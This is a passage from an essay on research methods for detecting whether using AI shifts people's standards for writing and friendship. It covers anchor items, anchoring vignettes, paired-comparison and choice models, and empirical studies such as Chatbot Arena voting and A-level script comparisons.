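| Different use of the scale | The numbers fall, but she would keep or send the same letters as before | Her decisions about letters change too |
| Wish to please the researcher | Ratings follow whatever result she thinks the researcher expects | Ratings are the same whatever she has been told to expect |
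| Chance | The shift disappears when she judges the same letters several times and the researcher averages the results | The average has moved |

Beliefs, habit and taste are easy to confuse with one another. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on why so many people use Google. Requiring people to actively choose a search engine barely increased Bing's share. But Google users who were paid to try Bing came to think better of it, and many preferred to keep using it. The researchers switched other users' default to Bing, and many of them never switched back, which is consistent with inattention.

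An observer might think that any of these people had acquired a taste for Bing. The results also show why a test for habit has to include trying both options. A researcher who had only required an active choice might have concluded that people preferred Google, when many of them underrated Bing.

A change in scale use is the hardest alternative explanation to distinguish from recalibration, because either could lead someone to give a lower number to the same perceived quality. If the woman has only become more reluctant to give high numbers, her other behavior need not change, but if she has become harder to satisfy, she should also discard letters she would once have kept, or rewrite drafts she would once have sent. The researcher therefore needs at least one judgment that she makes without a rating scale and that has consequences for her.

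To test whether a wish to please affects the ratings, the researcher can tell some randomly chosen participants that people usually become stricter over time, and tell others that people usually become more lenient. A gap between the two groups would show how far expectations alone can move the ratings. It is safer still if participants don't know the study is about AI.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) points out that people who are nearly indifferent between two options may, by chance, choose differently when they see the same pair again. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) assembled 323 earlier experiments that had compared people's direct choices with the values they put on the same options. The traditional test treats any difference between the two measurements as evidence against stable preferences. After working out how large a difference noise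 alone could produce, the paper could not reject stable preferences in most of the experiments. A difference between two noisy measurements is therefore weak evidence of change, although this result doesn't prove that the preferences were stable.

More than one explanation can be true at once. If half a point of the woman's two-point fall disappears when she learns who wrote the letter, beliefs account for that half point and the remaining 1.5 points still need explaining.

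### A template for the claim

A testable claim about a standard has eight parts. The right-hand column fills them in for good writing, with figures chosen for illustration.

| Part of the claim | Example: good writing |
|---|---|
| Who | Adults who write personal letters or long emails every week and have not used AI to draft them |
| Which exposure | Drafting or rewriting most of those messages with an AI system |
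| Which standard | The weight of personal voice, relative to clarity, in judging whether a letter is good |
| Judged on what materials | 40 letters by people the participants don't know, all written before 2020, without names or dates, and varying separately in clarity and voice |
| In which direction | The weight of voice falls |
| By how much | By at least 0.10 more than in the comparison group, from a starting weight of about 0.60 |
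| Over what time | Twelve months |
| Compared with whom | Similar people, assigned at random to go on writing without AI |

Researchers have to state the direction of the suspected change because the opposite change is also plausible. If clear prose becomes common and distinctive prose rare, people may come to value voice more. A researcher who would accept a change in either direction as proof that "AI changes taste" is making a much weaker claim.

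The claim should specify a change large enough to matter. Here a change of 0.10 would weight clarity and voice equally at 0.50, and the woman's two letters would tie at 6.0, so the friend's letter would lose its lead. A study refutes the claim if it rules out a change of 0.10 or more. If the plausible range runs from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.05, the study neither refutes nor supports the claim.

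The wording also determines which findings would not support the claim. If the AI users rated all 40 letters a point lower but weighted voice as before, that would suggest recalibration, and this claim would still have failed. A researcher who suspects recalibration too should write it down as a second claim, with its own direction and amount, before seeing any ratings. Neither claim implies that the change would be bad for anyone.

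The same eight parts apply to friendship, but the materials are harder to supply. Participants could judge written descriptions of friends who differ in candor and availability. The claim would then be about how people judge described friends, and the researcher would need further evidence that they judge their own friends the same way.

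## Measuring with materials that stay the same

To find out whether people's judgment of letters has changed, a researcher needs to have them judge the same letters each time. An anchor item is a fixed text, recording or description that the same people judge at every wave of a study. Because the item stays the same, a different verdict must come from a change in the judge or in the circumstances of judging.

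Suppose people who have begun drafting with AI rate two sets of messages out of 10, at the start of a study and again a year later. One set is the ten most recent messages from each person's friends. The other is ten messages between strangers, which the researchers choose at the start and never change.

| | First wave | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' latest messages | 6.8 | 6.3 | −0.5 |
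| Fixed messages | 6.4 | 5.9 | −0.5 |

The fixed messages can't have got worse, so the fall of 0.5 in their scores must come from the judges. Subtracting it from the fall for the friends' messages leaves zero, so the friends write as well as they did before. A researcher who saw only the first row might conclude that the friends had begun to write worse messages.

The same subtraction can reveal changes that cancel each other out. If ratings of friends' messages had stayed at 6.8 while ratings of the fixed messages fell by 0.5, the friends' messages would have improved by half a point and the judges would have become stricter by the same amount.

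This method assumes that people judge the fixed messages and the real ones by the same standard. Someone may grow impatient with strangers' messages but stay lenient with her friends, so the fixed messages should resemble the real ones in length, subject and tone.

### Changing verdicts on unchanged AI models

The closest large-scale match to this design comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed.

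The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share averaged 17.1 percent. Visitors judged fourteen of the pairs often in both years, and the share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

Harsher voters could have replaced milder ones, so Chen and colleagues also compared voters with themselves over time. Among voters active for at least a month, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes. The site identifies voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. Voters who arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had picked up a stricter standard elsewhere.

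Across the whole site, these changes nearly canceled out. Visitors rejected both answers in 19.4 percent of votes in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024. Yet the models improved enough over that period that an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against an average model from May 2023.

The simplest explanation for a rise in rejections is recalibration. In the researchers' model, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below her threshold, so she rejects more as her threshold rises. But a voter who has learned to spot errors will also reject more answers, even if her threshold stays the same, and researchers can't tell from the votes which has happened. Chen and colleagues suggest testing people on answers with known flaws. If voters find no more of the flaws than before but reject more of the answers, their threshold has probably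 risen.

The anchors were also less constant than a fixed letter, because the models stayed the same but each visitor wrote a new prompt and received new answers. Controlling for the language, content, difficulty and length of the prompts reduced the monthly rise only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.57 points, so harder prompts are unlikely to explain much of it. Saved pairs of answers to the same prompt would be a better test.

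The researchers also tested the subtraction on 18 frequently judged models. The share of "both are bad" votes on pairs that included a given model rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. When the researchers subtracted the monthly changes estimated from pairs without that model, the average rise fell to 0.19 points. Most of the apparent decline of any one model was therefore a change that all the models shared.

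### How surrounding items change a rating

A fixed item can get a different rating because of the other items rated with it. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) took recordings from a test in which listeners had rated 187 sources of speech, mostly computer voices, on a five-point scale. They then had new listeners rate the same recordings from only the best 93, 46, 23 or 11 sources. One computer voice scored 1.28 points lower when listeners heard only the top 11, five of which were human speakers.

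None of the top 11 received a rating of 1 in the original test, but listeners gave many 1s when they heard only those 11. People tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale, whatever they are rating. Each test used different listeners, so nobody's standard had changed over time.

Something similar happens when people rate old items alongside new ones. Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, tested computer voices from 2013 alongside four modern ones. Cooper and Yamagishi report that the ratings of the three older voices fell by a full point, although their order stayed the same. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, collected new ratings of recordings from tests held since 2008. Within each test, the voices' old and new scores correlated at 0.91 or higher, but the typical gap between them ranged from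 0.09 to 0.77 points. The listeners and the mix of recordings had both changed, so nobody can say how much of that gap comes from a change in what people expect of a computer voice.

In the messages example, this effect could produce a false result. If participants rate the fixed messages together with polished AI drafts that friends have started sending, the fixed ones may look worse just by contrast. Researchers can avoid this by having participants rate the fixed messages in a separate session and keeping the whole set the same, including its best and worst messages. The aim is to let what participants have read over the past year affect their ratings while keeping what they have read in the past ten minutes the same at every wave.

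### Remembered items and parallel sets

Participants may also remember an item. Someone who recalls rating a message 7 may rate it 7 again to be consistent, which would hide a real change. They may like it more because it is familiar, or less because they are bored with it. Longer gaps between ratings and larger sets of items make remembering less likely, but people can remember a striking message for a year.

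The usual alternative is to rotate parallel sets of different messages, matched for qualities such as length, clarity and voice. The matching will never be perfect, so half the participants should start with set A and half with set B.

Suppose that set B happens to be better by 0.3 points and that everyone becomes stricter by 0.5 points over the year.

| | First wave | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
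| Half who start with set A | A: 6.0 | B: 5.8 | −0.2 |
| Half who start with set B | B: 6.3 | A: 5.5 | −0.8 |

Neither half alone gives the right answer of −0.5, but their average does, because the difference between the sets raises one half's result by as much as it lowers the other's. If everyone had judged A first and B second, the researcher would have missed more than half of the change.

Repeating a few items is still useful. If ratings fall by only 0.1 for the repeated messages but by 0.5 for the rotated sets, participants are probably remembering their old answers.

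### Anchoring vignettes

A researcher can store a description of a friendship and show it to a participant again a year later, which is impossible with the friendship itself. King, Murray and colleagues developed this idea into a method called anchoring vignettes in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). People rate themselves on a scale, then use the same scale to rate several imaginary people from descriptions. Everyone gets the same descriptions, so differences in how people rate them reveal differences in how they use the scale.

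In one survey, researchers asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. Respondents also rated how much say five imaginary people without clean drinking water had. The one with the least, Moses, can't vote and "suffers in silence". When the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating with the same person's ratings of the imaginary people, the Mexicans ranked above the Chinese. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below Moses's.

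The simplest version of the method uses only rank. With three described friends, a participant's own friend can fall in seven positions, from below the first to above the third, counting ties. Suppose a man rates his own friend 4 out of 5 and the three described friends 2, 3 and 5. A year later he gives his friend a 3 and the described friends 1, 2 and 4. His friend is still between the second and the third, so the lower rating reflects a change in how he judges.

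King and colleagues also provide a statistical version, based on a standard method called ordered probit. In this model each person perceives the described friend at some level on a continuous scale, with random error, and the answer depends on which cutpoints that level falls between:

perceived level = true level of the vignette + random error

answer = category k, if the perceived level is between cutpoint k − 1 and cutpoint k

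The true level of a vignette is the same for everyone, but the cutpoints can vary with characteristics such as age or country. The first cutpoint is a weighted sum of those characteristics. Each later cutpoint equals the previous one plus an exponential term, which is always positive, so the cutpoints stay in order. In a panel, the characteristics could include the wave and how much the person has used AI.

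For example, suppose the friend described in a vignette has a true level of 1.0, the random error has a standard deviation of 1, and the cutpoint between "friend" and "close friend" is at 0.8. Then 58 percent of people will call him a close friend. If the cutpoint rises to 1.3, only 38 percent will. The statistical model estimates the cutpoints from such percentages. Participants don't all have to rate every vignette, and researchers can leave all vignettes out of some waves.

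Two assumptions have to hold. The first is response consistency, which means people use the scale in the same way for the imaginary person as for the real one. It would fail if a man expected more of his own friends than of imaginary ones. The second is vignette equivalence, which means everyone understands the description as showing the same level of the same thing, apart from random error. In comparisons over time, the second assumption rules out some of the changes a researcher may be looking for. If reciprocity drops out of a man's idea of friendship, he no longer places a one-sided friendship at the same level as before, so the vignette can't serve as a fixed reference for his ratings.

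There is some evidence that the method works. According to *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, people in Slovakia did better than people in China on an eye chart test but rated their own eyesight worse. Correcting the ratings with vignettes gave the same order as the eye chart. However, Hu, Lee and colleagues say in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (2022) that surveys often violate the method's assumptions, and they try pictures in place of text.

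The guide recommends concrete vignettes, spaced across the range where most people's own answers fall. It advises asking about the person's own case first, since the vignettes could influence that answer. It then recommends presenting the vignettes in random order, because people who see them in order tend to put one in each category.

The results are less encouraging when the same people rate the same vignettes twice than in these comparisons between countries. Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, asked 100 patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis to rate the quality of life of 16 imaginary patients. Three to six months later, 93 of them rated the vignettes again. The researchers had chosen patients whose doctors expected their health to change, because a response shift is most likely then.

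Patients' ratings of the 16 vignettes agreed poorly with their own earlier ratings, scoring between 0.11 and 0.55 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. The average rating changed significantly for only three vignettes, each time toward a better quality of life. Individual ratings had mostly shifted in no common direction. The researchers had also asked patients to think aloud as they rated, but this didn't show whether anyone's way of judging had changed. They concluded that vignettes might not be suitable for studying response shift, at least for these patients and this questionnaire.

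That conclusion seems right for individuals. Changes in the ratings of a single vignette typically had a standard deviation of about 20 points on a 100-point scale, so one patient's change on one vignette means very little. The average across all 93 patients is more informative. A shared shift of more than about 4 points would usually have stood out from the noise, so a large one is unlikely. But patients could still have shifted in opposite directions, since if half became stricter and half more lenient, the ratings would also show poor agreement and a steady average. Asking some patients to rate the vignettes again after a week would help, because equally large changes within a week could hardly come from a slow change of standard.

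Better descriptions may not solve the problem either. Topp and colleagues first wrote vignettes that covered every aspect of an imaginary patient's life, but testers found these too long and complex. The shorter versions were clear and manageable, but people who had never had a particular impairment found it harder to put themselves in the patient's place and were less likely to use the scale as they would when rating themselves. A vignette about a friend who confides only in a chatbot could cause the same difficulty.

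### Looking for changes inside a questionnaire

Many existing panels contain neither anchor items nor vignettes, only the same questionnaire at each wave. Structural equation models offer a way to look for response shift in such data. They assume that answers to several questions all depend on one underlying quantity that nobody observes directly. For a questionnaire about a friendship, with questions on availability, candor, loyalty and fun, the underlying quantity would be how good the friendship is. Each answer then follows an equation:

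answer = intercept + (loading × quality of the friendship) + error

The intercept sets the general level of the answers to that question. The loading is how much the answers rise when the friendship is one point better.

| What changes between waves | Usual interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An intercept | Recalibration | People with equally good friendships now give lower marks for availability |
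| A loading | Reprioritization | Marks for availability now rise and fall more closely with the quality of the friendship |
| Which loadings are zero | Reconceptualization | Marks for candor no longer have anything to do with it |

A loading describes how answers vary together across many people, which is not quite the same as a weight in a person's judgment. It could therefore change because friends who are available have also become better friends in other ways.

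Oreel, Nieuwkerk and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift after coronary revascularization*, used this approach with 191 heart patients, who filled in two questionnaires before a procedure to restore blood flow and again three months later. The researchers first found a model that fitted the answers from both dates. They then forced the intercepts and loadings to be equal at both dates and checked whether the fit became significantly worse, which would mean something had changed. To find out what, they repeatedly freed the one parameter that most improved the fit, until no sensible improvement remained. They found recalibration and reprioritization in a general health questionnaire and reconceptualization in a shorter one about heart disease.

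Oreel and colleagues expected that correcting for these shifts would give better estimates of how much patients' lives had improved. But the corrected estimates agreed no better than the uncorrected ones with patients' own reports of how much they had changed, or with changes in how much heart symptoms limited them. This is disappointing for the method, although patients' accounts of their own improvement depend on memory and are a weak standard for comparison.

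A more serious limitation for a study of AI use is that the method assumes most of the questions have not shifted, because it uses the stable ones to detect the others. Suppose that all four friendship questions have a loading of 0.8 and that people become stricter on every one by 0.5 points. The average answers would be the same as if the friendships had become 0.625 points worse (0.5 ÷ 0.8), so a researcher would report worse friendships and no recalibration. If AI has raised people's expectations of friends on every question, this test could miss the change completely.

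### How much the reviews establish

Researchers who look for response shift usually report finding it. *Detection of response shift in health-related quality of life studies* (Ortega-Gómez, Vicente-Galindo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 107 articles from 2010 to 2020. Seventy-six found a response shift, 30 did not, and one didn't report whether it had. The most common methods were the then-test, which asks patients to rate their earlier state again from memory, and a structural equation approach like the one above. Across methods, recalibration was found 73 times, reprioritization 34 times and reconceptualization 16 times. Only 19 articles used more than one method, so few results could be checked against a second.

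Counting studies makes response shift look more common than it is. Most of the 150 studies that Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed found at least one shift, but together they tested 4,868 possible effects, about 32 per study, and detected only 793 (16.3 percent). If a researcher runs 32 independent tests, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 81 percent. An overall test at the start, like the one in the heart study, reduces that risk. Some of the shifts are probably real, since 16.3 percent is about three times the rate that false alarms alone would produce. The shifts were small, with typical effects for reprioritization and reconceptualization rarely exceeding 0.15 standard deviations.

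Even when a method detects a real change, that change may not be a response shift. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021) examined 11 methods in *Critical examination of current response shift methods* and found alternative explanations for every method's results. They imagine patients who rate their worst pain lower than before, although their pain in general has hardly changed. The patients may have got used to pain, which would be recalibration, or they may have taken painkillers that work only on acute pain. A structural equation model would show the same pattern in both cases. Similarly, lower marks for availability could mean that people expect faster replies or that their friends have become slower to answer.

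The methods can also fail to distinguish one kind of shift from another, such as reprioritization from a recalibration that stretches only part of the scale. Researchers don't fully agree on how to label the results. Sébille and colleagues treat a change in average vignette ratings as a sign of reprioritization, but a uniform fall in the ratings of very different vignettes looks more like recalibration. Most of the methods also rely on the assumption that most people shift in the same direction, which Topp's patients did not.

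### Blind paired comparison

All the methods so far rely on rating scales or other absolute judgments. In a paired comparison, the judge sees two items and says only which is better. She has no scale to use differently from year to year, and becoming stricter toward both items doesn't change which one she prefers.

The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into a measure of quality. It gives each item a number, and the difference between two numbers determines how often one item beats the other:

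chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(quality of A − quality of B))

The model gives each item a score for quality, and a computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices. Two items with equal scores each win half the time. An item that scores one unit higher than another wins 73 percent of the time, and one that scores two units higher wins 88 percent. Only the differences between scores have meaning, so they show how an item compares with others but not whether it is good.

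Jones, Wheadon and colleagues used this method in *Fifty years of A-level mathematics* to test the common complaint that the same A-level grade now requires less mathematics. A-levels are examinations that many students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take before university. In the terms used here, a grade boundary is a cutpoint, and the complaint is that examiners have lowered it.

Trained examiners had found it hard to investigate changes in standards by the ordinary method of marking old and new work. In a 1980 study, examiners graded scripts from 1963 and 1973 by the 1973 criteria. Because the syllabus had changed, they gave no credit for some of what the 1963 students had achieved.

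Examiners' standards can also drift from year to year. Jones and colleagues cite Stringer's (2012) suggestion that examiners give borderline candidates the benefit of the doubt, and that this leniency accumulates. An examination board could check for this by mixing a few scripts from earlier years into each new batch without telling the examiners which ones they are.

The researchers obtained 66 scripts from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012 with grades of A, B or E (the lowest pass), though none with a B from 1996. To hide the age of the scripts, they retyped the questions, and one researcher copied out the answers by hand. They then split the scripts into 546 answers to single questions. Twenty doctoral students in mathematics each judged 250 pairs of answers, deciding which writer was "the better mathematician". None of them guessed that the study was about standards over time.

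In the 5,000 judgments, a recent B came out about level with an E from the 1960s. The decline seems to have happened between 1968 and 1996, since the researchers found no evidence of a further fall by 2012. However, that last comparison used only 24 scripts, too few to detect a small fall.

The difficulty of the questions might have influenced the judges, since a strong student who struggles with a hard question can look worse than a weaker one who completes an easy question. To check this, the researchers wrote full-mark answers to every question and had 18 of the judges compare them. The answers to the 1960s questions again came out ahead, so easier questions had not made the recent students look better than they were. But this also suggests that some of the earlier students' lead came from the questions they were set, because answers to the older papers seemed to show a better mathematician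 even when all the answers deserved full marks.

Copying everything into one format was a lot of work, but it seems to matter. A follow-up study, *Comparing examination standards without graded candidate scripts* (Jones, Foster and Hunter, 2022), found that retyping the papers was necessary, and that judges could reliably compare how demanding the papers were without seeing any students' answers. Research on letters also needs to use one format, because a reader who recognizes a letter as old may assume that a person wrote it without help.

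### Judging the same pairs at both dates

The judges in the A-level study applied the values of their own time, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. Mathematicians in 1964 might have cared more about elegant proofs, for example, and ranked the same scripts differently. Today's judges can show that a grade boundary has moved by today's standards, but not whether mathematicians now value different things. That would require judgments of the same pairs from 1964, which nobody collected. Researchers studying AI and taste will have the same problem if they start too late. In ten years they will still be able to get letters from 2019, but they will have this year's judgments of those letters only if someone records them now.

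If the same people judge the same pairs at both dates, their choices can show whether they now weight features differently. The most useful pairs make the judge give up one feature to get another, such as the rambling letter with a distinctive voice (3 for clarity, 9 for voice) and the clear but impersonal one (9 for clarity, 3 for voice). The table shows how often the woman would prefer her friend's letter if one point of perceived quality equals one Bradley-Terry unit.

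| | Weight of voice | Lead of the friend's letter | Chance that she prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.60 | 1.2 | 77% |
| After recalibration | 0.60 | 1.2 | 77% |
| After voice loses 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 50% |
| After voice loses 0.30 | 0.30 | −2.4 | 8% |

Recalibration does not affect these choices, however strict she has become. If the weight she gives to voice falls by 0.10, she is equally likely to choose either option.

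A judge who has merely become careless will also drift toward 50 percent, because she chooses more at random. The researcher should therefore include some pairs in which one letter is both clearer and more personal. If the judge still picks that letter as often as before, carelessness can't explain the change. Votes on Chatbot Arena allow a similar check. Visitors who chose one of the two answers picked the stronger model's answer at about the same rate throughout 2024, while the share who rejected both kept rising, so voters probably hadn't stopped paying attention. They may still have changed how much they valued different qualities, because the rate combines many pairs and shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

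Because paired comparisons can't detect recalibration, Chen and colleagues recommend asking, for every pair, both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. For letters, the second question could be whether the participant would be content to have sent each one. If she rejects more letters but makes the same choices between them, her cutpoints have probably moved. If she starts choosing the impersonal letters, her weights may have changed, though her recent expectations of letters could also reverse her preference, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model.

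## Inferring standards from what people choose, keep and write

People rarely rate letters out of 10 outside a study, but they judge writing all the time when they decide what to do with it. The woman who drafts her letters with an AI system picks one draft over another, sends it unchanged, edits a sentence, or throws it away and starts again. Each of these is a behavioral proxy, an action from which a researcher can infer a person's standard without asking for a rating. The standard is only one of the things that affect what she does, however.

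The table ranks five proxies for standards of good writing, starting with the most direct.

| Proxy | What it can reveal | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind choices between texts | Weights | Attention, ability to notice a feature, recent expectations |
| Accepting or rejecting a draft | The cutpoint for "good enough to send" | Better drafts, the effort of writing another |
| Edits before sending | Which features a person will work for | Better drafts, skill, careless reading |
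| Effort | How much quality matters to her overall | Speed, skill, deadlines |
| Style of unaided writing | Which features she produces | Skill, habit, what her readers expect |

Someone choosing between two finished letters only has to judge them. A writer also needs the skill to produce what she likes, and she may be trying to please somebody else.

### Estimating weights from choices

The Bradley-Terry model gives each letter a single score for quality. A logit model splits that score into features:

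chance of choosing letter A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−D)

D = (c × A's lead in clarity) + (v × A's lead in voice)

The coefficients c and v measure how strongly a one-point lead in each feature influences the choice. The relative weight of voice is v / (c + v).

Suppose the woman judges many pairs of letters. In some pairs, the letters have equal voice but one is two points clearer, and she picks the clearer one 69 percent of the time. The natural logarithm of the odds, 69 to 31, is 0.80. Dividing 0.80 by the two-point lead gives a c of 0.40. In other pairs, the letters are equally clear but one has two points more voice, and she picks that one 77 percent of the time. The same steps give a v of 0.60, so the weight of voice is 0.60.

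A year later, she picks the clearer letter 80 percent of the time and the more personal one 65 percent. Now c is about 0.70 and v about 0.30, so the weight of voice has halved.

Carelessness could also explain the results from the voice pairs alone. The last column of percentages in the table comes from pairs in which one letter scores two points higher than the other on voice and two points lower on clarity.

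| | Picks the clearer letter | Picks the more personal letter | Picks voice over clarity | Weight of voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 69% | 77% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Weight of voice halves | 80% | 65% | 31% | 0.30 |
| She only becomes careless | 60% | 65% | 55% | 0.60 |

A logit coefficient reflects both how much a feature matters to a person and how consistently that person chooses. Carelessness that halves both coefficients does not change their ratio, so researchers should compare ratios between waves. They should also say in advance whether they expect the coefficient v or the weight of voice to halve. If v alone had fallen by half, with c still at 0.40, the weight of voice would have dropped only to 0.43.

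Real letters differ in many ways at once, so the model has to estimate all the coefficients together. It can't separate clarity from voice if every clear letter in the set is also impersonal. And if the personal letters are longer, a taste for long letters will look like a taste for voice. One person's weights are also imprecise (after 100 choices on the voice pairs, v would be uncertain by about ±0.23), so averages over many people are more useful.

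To test the method, researchers can ask some participants to choose by a known rule, such as counting voice twice as much as clarity. If the model doesn't return a weight near 0.67 for voice, there is a problem with the letters or their feature scores. Repeating the pairs after a week shows how much the weights vary by chance. Researchers should also ask which letter in each pair sounds more personal, since someone who no longer notices voice will stop choosing it even if they value it as much as ever.

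Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, start from the same kind of weighted sum. They used the judgments of 101 readers on 1,471 stories by people and AI models, and described each story by 17 features, such as sentence length and how much its emotional tone varies. For each reader, they trained a separate model on the differences between pairs of stories. They tried both a logit model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can capture features that matter only together. The random forest predicted preferences better, so a weighted sum probably misses part of how people judge fiction.

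The readers fell into two clusters. The preferences of the first, mainly lay readers, depended more on readability and rich language, while those of the second, mainly experts, depended more on themes, rhetorical variety and emotional tone. But the stories came from five collections, and the lay readers and experts had mostly judged different ones, so part of the difference may come from the stories.

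Their measure has another weakness for studying change. It shows how much a feature helps predict a reader's preferences, but not whether she wants more or less of it. A reader who went from loving polish to hating it could get the same score both times.

### Readers who disagree about AI prose

The most detailed blind choices between human and AI prose come from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Twenty-eight writers from top American creative writing programs wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Three AI models from 2024 did the same from written instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, ChatGPT, by training it further on the complete works of individual authors.

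Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which. They chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with a college education. The results are odds ratios, where a number above 1 means readers favored the AI excerpt.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
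|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Prompted AI, closeness to style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 1.87 | 5.42 |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness to style | 8.16 | 16.65 |

The ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are. An odds ratio of 1.87 here means trained writers picked the AI excerpt about 58 percent of the time, and 5.42 means about 70 percent.

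When judging which text was better written, trained writers tended to reject excerpts of prompted AI prose that an AI detector rated as machine-made, while general readers did not mark them down. Stylistic features, especially clichés, accounted for about 16 percent of this effect among the trained writers.

These results don't show how much weight readers gave to clarity or voice, because the logit model included only who had written the excerpt and which group the reader belonged to. Readers' explanations give some idea of what mattered to them. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyzed short written reasons from 28 expert and 131 lay judges in an experiment of the same design. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and devices such as imagery. The two groups may weight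 these features differently, but a better test would score the excerpts on each feature and include the scores in a choice model.

The general readers also agreed little with one another about the quality of prompted prose. Their kappa was 0.08, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, while the trained writers reached 0.41. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected lower agreement among general readers, whose tastes are more diverse, but inattention would also lower agreement. Showing readers some of the pairs again would help distinguish the two explanations, because readers with unusual tastes should repeat their choices more consistently than readers clicking at random.

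None of this shows that a standard changed. The researchers compared different groups of readers, who may have differed before any of them read AI prose. The reversal after fine-tuning came from new texts, so readers with stable standards could have produced it.

The studies could still be the first wave of a panel. The excerpts are fixed, the choices were blind, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon have released their prompts, choices and reasons. A later team would need to bring back the same readers, show them the same pairs and find out how much AI writing they had read in between. The pairs would still work as anchor items even with the models long out of date, because an anchor item only has to stay the same.

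The 28 writers would be harder to test again. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them after telling them that AI had written some of the excerpts they preferred. Many lost confidence in their ability to tell good AI writing from human writing. Some came to value the process and intention behind writing more than how it reads. If that change lasted, it would be reconceptualization, because their idea of good writing would now include who wrote it and why. Interviews soon after such a shock are weak evidence that the change will last. The writers also can't judge those excerpts blind again, so a second wave would need matched pairs they hadn't seen.

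### Accepting, editing and spending effort

A person who uses a writing assistant decides whether each draft is good enough to send. Suppose a woman sent 40 percent of her drafts unchanged last year and sends 60 percent now. If the quality of last year's drafts was normally distributed with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, her cutpoint, the lowest quality she would send unchanged, was about 6.25. The share would rise to 60 percent if her cutpoint fell to about 5.75, or if it stayed the same and the drafts improved by half a point.

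Offering her some of last year's drafts again would show which it was. Researchers should also vary how much effort it takes to reject a draft. She may send a mediocre one because rewriting it takes ten minutes, just as someone may confide in an AI rather than a friend because the friend is asleep. The researchers could offer her a second finished draft at the press of a key, on randomly chosen occasions. If she usually takes the second draft when it is better, she was accepting the first only to avoid the work of replacing it.

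People can be content with a text even when they see its faults. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked. Of those 55, 27 had the model write much of the text. The other 28 used it lightly or mostly for information and advice, and 12 of those 28 refused to let it write any of the essay.

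The heavy users described their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the people without AI described theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the result. The share of essays that took no stand was also 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than in the group without AI.

The heavy users may have stopped caring about voice, but they may also never have cared much about it in an essay for a stranger's study, or have thought that better organization made up for the loss. The randomization doesn't settle this, because the researchers assigned access to AI but participants chose to use it heavily. People who cared less about voice may have been the ones who handed over the writing. Comparing all 55 with all 45 would avoid that problem and show the effect of having access. Even then, a single session can't show whether anyone's standard had changed, unless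 the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to voice both before and after it.

Researchers can learn more about particular features from edits. If an AI draft drops the woman's contractions and anecdotes and she puts them back, voice still matters to her. If she used to restore them and no longer does, voice may matter less to her, the drafts may be dropping fewer of them, or she may have stopped reading carefully. Researchers can test this by giving her the same draft at each wave, with 20 personal details removed and a few obvious mistakes added. If she restores 12 details in the first year and 5 in the second but corrects as many mistakes as before, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

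Inferring a writer's standards from her edits only works if the researcher can tell them from the AI tool's. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays that university students had drafted in 2021 and revised after expert feedback, then had three AI models revise the same drafts using the same feedback. The students mostly made small changes that took the essays in different directions. The models replaced far more of the vocabulary and shifted the essays' meaning in the same direction, and they made large changes even when asked for minimal edits. A final text may therefore differ greatly from the first draft even though the writer herself changed hardly a word, so researchers need the version history.

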